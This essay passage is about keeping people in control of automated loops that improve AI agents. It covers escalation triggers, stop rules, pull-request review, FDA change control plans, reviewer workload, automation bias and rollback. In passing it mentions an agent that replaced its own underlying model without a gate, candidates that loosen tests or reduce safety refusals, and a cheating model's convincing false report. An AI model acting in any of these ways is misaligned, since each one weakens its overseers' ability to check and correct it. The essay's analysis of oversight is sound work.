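The same goes for gathering more evidence. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tended to settle on the first defensible idea and write its report. In one run it tried to stop at a candidate whose score was within noise of the baseline, but a control program outside the agent blocked the stop and required more work. The program also intervened in another run, which still ended with the baseline as its answer, so the extra searching did not produce a spurious improvement. But almost every serious candidate scored within noise of the baseline, and the choice between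 them depended on an audit of other properties.

### What should trigger escalation

Five situations usually justify asking a person, and ordinary code can detect most of them.

| Trigger | Example | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed results | The candidate fixes six tasks and breaks three important ones | Count wins and regressions separately |
| A change to the tests or the gate | The candidate doubles a time limit in the test suite | Compare the edited files with a protected list |
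| Wider permissions | The candidate needs write access to the customer database | Compare permissions before and after |
| Effects that nobody can undo | The candidate sends emails or makes payments | Block listed actions until a person approves them |
| Safety falls while the score rises | The agent completes 4% more tasks and refuses 2% fewer dangerous requests | Give the safety measure its own limit |

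The checks on permissions and permanent effects have to come before the test run, because the test run can itself have a permanent effect, such as sending an email. The other checks can wait until the gate has scored the candidate. This saves the reviewer's time, since most candidates fail on the score.

A person needs to decide whether to keep a change to the gate, because the loop would otherwise evaluate that change by the standard it introduces. For mixed results or a drop in safety, a person can often set the rule in advance by choosing a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest drop in a measure that the loop may accept. The loop then needs to escalate only the cases that the margin doesn't cover.

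A list of triggers for human review can catch only the changes that are checked against it. In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported that an agent doing routine maintenance had replaced its own underlying model, a change that was never submitted to a gate.

### Loops that never ask

*Autoresearch* takes the opposite approach. According to Verdent, a company that makes coding tools, Karpathy's original instructions, like the Apple version, forbid the agent to ask whether to continue, and they include the words "NEVER STOP." Some later loops enforce such a ban. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) has a similar one, and if its agent stops anyway, a program sends it the message "Continue." The researchers typically let it run for 50 to 200 rounds.

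Verdent argues that the instruction works because the problem is tightly constrained, with one file, one metric and one graphics processor. A bad experiment wastes about five minutes, and git undoes the edit. The agent isn't allowed to edit the scoring code, and its task doesn't require new permissions or messages to the outside world. Most of the five triggers in the table therefore shouldn't arise, though all of them could in a loop that edits a customer-service agent.

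Other loops stop when they meet a preset condition. *AgentDisCo* (2026), a system for research agents, ends its loop when the score reaches a target of 9, after five rounds in a row without a new best, or after 20 rounds. The five-round rule would have worked badly for *autoresearch*, because only about one experiment in 35 produced an improvement in Karpathy's longer run. If the improvements were spread evenly, any five experiments in a row had an 87% chance of containing none.

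A loop can also ask for help without stopping. It queues the doubtful candidate for a person to review, keeps the current version for now and tries other changes. The current version may have changed by the time the person reviews the candidate, so an approved candidate needs a new test against it. If the candidate was a real improvement, every experiment run during the wait started from a weaker version than it could have.

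The loop should also pass the person's answer to the proposer, or the same question may come up again the next night. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) saves the operator's response as a read-only file alongside the earlier versions and then resumes the loop. Its final selection is stricter than its selection during the run and excludes any version that failed even one judge.

### Two working arrangements

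Software teams usually hand over a decision with a *pull request*, a proposed change that waits until somebody merges it into the shared code. Sechdeva's *Closing the Loop* describes a loop at Salesforce that edits the instructions of an AI system that writes skills. The loop learns from human reviewers' comments on new skills.

It is scheduled weekly, but it runs only if there are at least 15 merged pull requests to learn from and none of its own earlier proposals is still open. A language model groups repeated comments and ranks them by frequency and severity. An editing agent then makes at most five improvements and changes at most 100 lines. The result goes through three checks:

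- 20 requests that test whether a skill activates when it should, with more than 80 other skills competing
- 21 fixed rules about format and naming
- a language model's assessment of quality

Any regression ends the attempt. If the new instructions pass, the loop opens a draft pull request for a person to review.

The loop applied changes in two of its first six cycles. Three cycles stopped because there were too few new comments to learn from. Before the seventh cycle, Salesforce changed its formatting conventions, and reviewers of five pull requests pointed out the same outdated guidance. The loop then scanned 34 pull requests, found ten repeated complaints and acted on five, its maximum. Over the seven cycles, the reviewers had at most 300 changed lines to read, and never more than one proposal at a time.

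Salesforce still requires a person to approve changes to the skills themselves. Some other changes, including those to evaluation datasets and bot settings, can merge without a person if they pass the automatic tests and a review bot and no comments are still open. Sechdeva counts these changes as low-risk, which is debatable for evaluation datasets. A wrong answer in a dataset harms no user directly, but if a gate relies on that dataset, it can favour worse versions for months.

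Pydantic's *When agents improve agents* describes a less restricted loop that works on the company's own software. A scheduled program watches test results and review comments on GitHub and starts a new agent when something changes. The loop has opened 65 pull requests, and Pydantic has merged 22 of them, about a third. Pydantic doesn't explain what happened to the other 43, and some may still have been waiting. If each of the 65 took ten minutes to review, the team would have spent about half an hour of review on every change it merged.

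Pydantic also sells an optimizer that reads an agent's failures and proposes a better prompt but doesn't apply it. The company wants people to check the judge too, by comparing its verdicts with those of someone who knows the subject and by keeping a version history of the marking criteria. Correcting a biased judge helps more than correcting a single verdict because it improves every later decision.

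### A legal version for medical software

The FDA has turned this division of labour into a legal procedure, which was only a proposal in 2019, when Feng and colleagues simulated their approval policies. Under the current rules, set out in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes its future updates when it first applies to sell a device, and the FDA reviews that plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned updates without a new application for each.

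The plan has three parts. The first lists the specific changes. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results the model must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the third part has to cover the changes in combination as well as one by one.

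The guidance includes hypothetical examples, which the FDA's 2024 edition sets out in detail:

| Software | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients | Retraining to reduce false alarms | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion analysis | Two more smartphones that meet the plan's camera requirements | A thermal camera, or a version for patients |
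| Ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients named in the plan | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Feeding tube check on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and more types of X-ray machine | Detection of collapsed lungs |

A change that tests well may still not be allowed. The collapsed-lung detector is as accurate as the approved feeding-tube check, but it needs a new application because the plan doesn't mention it. In the ventilator example, the plan covers the update, but the manufacturer couldn't test it the way the plan required, which corresponds to a change in the gate. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application too.

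In the alarm example, the manufacturer must show that false alarms have fallen significantly and that sensitivity is within a non-inferiority margin of the *original* device's. Like the Baseline policy in Feng and colleagues' simulations, this limits the total loss but doesn't protect later gains.

A plan can include updates that the software makes automatically, with no person approving each one. The FDA says it will consider these, and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries on what the software may change. The guidance is not binding, but under the law behind it, a manufacturer that departs from its approved plan may be selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seize.

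Few manufacturers use the procedure. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found approved plans for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). The researchers could not say why. One obvious obstacle for a keep-or-revert loop is that the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes, whereas a language model is attractive as a proposer because it suggests changes nobody has thought of. The loop would have to confine its proposer to the kinds of change in the plan, such as retraining on new data. Generative AI may eventually get its own rules. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, draft advice on it is among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months.

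### How much can one person review?

The reviewer's workload is easy to estimate:

review time = candidates × share escalated × minutes per case

For a loop that tries 100 candidates a night, about the rate Tan, in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, gives for *autoresearch*, the time needed each morning is:

| Share escalated | 5 minutes per case | 15 minutes per case | 30 minutes per case |
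|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 10% | 50 minutes | 2.5 hours | 5 hours |
| 30% | 2.5 hours | 7.5 hours | 15 hours |

If each case takes 15 minutes, one person can handle an escalation rate of 10%, but at 30% they would have time for little else. They would then be tempted to spend less time on each case. Five minutes may be enough to review a changed learning rate, but probably not a rewritten memory system.

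A person could instead review only the changes that the gate accepts. In the shorter *autoresearch* run that kept 15 of 83 changes, the reviewer would see about 18 cases per 100 candidates, which would take 4.5 hours. In Karpathy's run of 700 experiments, there would be 20 cases over two days, which would take five hours. Reviewing every accepted change is therefore realistic late in a run, when there are few of them. Those late changes are also the most likely to have passed by chance. A reviewer can't tell this from the code, so the loop should repeat the measurement before it requests a review.

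### Approval by habit

Even a reviewer with enough time may stop looking carefully if most of the cases they see are harmless. Suppose a loop produces 100 candidates a night, two of them harmful. The escalation rule catches 90% of the harmful ones and also flags 10% of the harmless ones, so the reviewer sees about 12 cases a night, of which about two are harmful. A reviewer who approves everything unread will be right about 84% of the time, and may not discover the mistakes for weeks.

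The best evidence that people defer to a machine's suggestions comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. These radiologists knew they were in a study and had no queue of other work. Reviewing code is a different task, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but a pull request with a confident summary and passing tests also suggests that the reviewer should approve it.

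Pydantic's reviewers had merged only a third of the proposals, so they evidently didn't approve everything. Salesforce's results are harder to interpret because Sechdeva measures success by the fall in the number of repeated review comments, which would also fall if reviewers became careless. The loop would then have too little to learn from and stop making changes, just as it would if the skills had become excellent. Sechdeva acknowledges part of the problem, noting that pull requests approved without real review have "no signal to mine". The surge of comments before the seventh cycle suggests that at least some reviewers were still paying attention.

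Planting a few candidates with known faults in the queue can test whether the reviewer catches them, much as Wahi plants impossible tasks for agents. If the reviewer approves four of 20 planted candidates, the review has caught 80% of them, though 20 cases give only a rough estimate of how often it catches such faults. Showing the reviewer the regressions before the agent's summary may also help, because peralice found a false account from a cheating model convincing.

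### Gradual release and rollback

A team can rely less on review if it limits the damage a bad change can do. In a *gradual release*, the new version handles a small share of real requests at first, and the team increases the share only as long as the results don't get worse. If they do, the team returns everyone to the old version, which is called a rollback. Pydantic sells the parts needed for this, including prompts with a version history and evaluators that score a sample of live requests. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for returning devices to an earlier version.

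Suppose an agent handles 10,000 requests a day and makes a serious mistake in 1% of them. A new version makes such mistakes in 3%, but the gate's tests missed this. If a slow release gives the new version 1% of requests, it makes about three serious mistakes on the first day. The old version would make three or more in 100 requests about 8% of the time, so the evidence is still weak. After a week, the new version has made about 21 serious mistakes and the old one would have made about seven, a difference that would almost never occur by chance. By then the slow release has caused about 14 extra mistakes, compared with about 1,400 if the new version had handled every request.

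Gradual release works only for problems that somebody measures and that appear quickly. If the new version writes slightly less secure code, a break-in may come a year later. A rollback also can't recall a payment. So gradual release can replace a person's approval for some mixed results, but not for permanent effects, wider permissions or a change to the gate.

A week of observation is also too slow for a loop that accepts several changes every night. The team can release a week's changes together, but if the bundle fails, rolling it back also removes the good changes until someone identifies the bad one.
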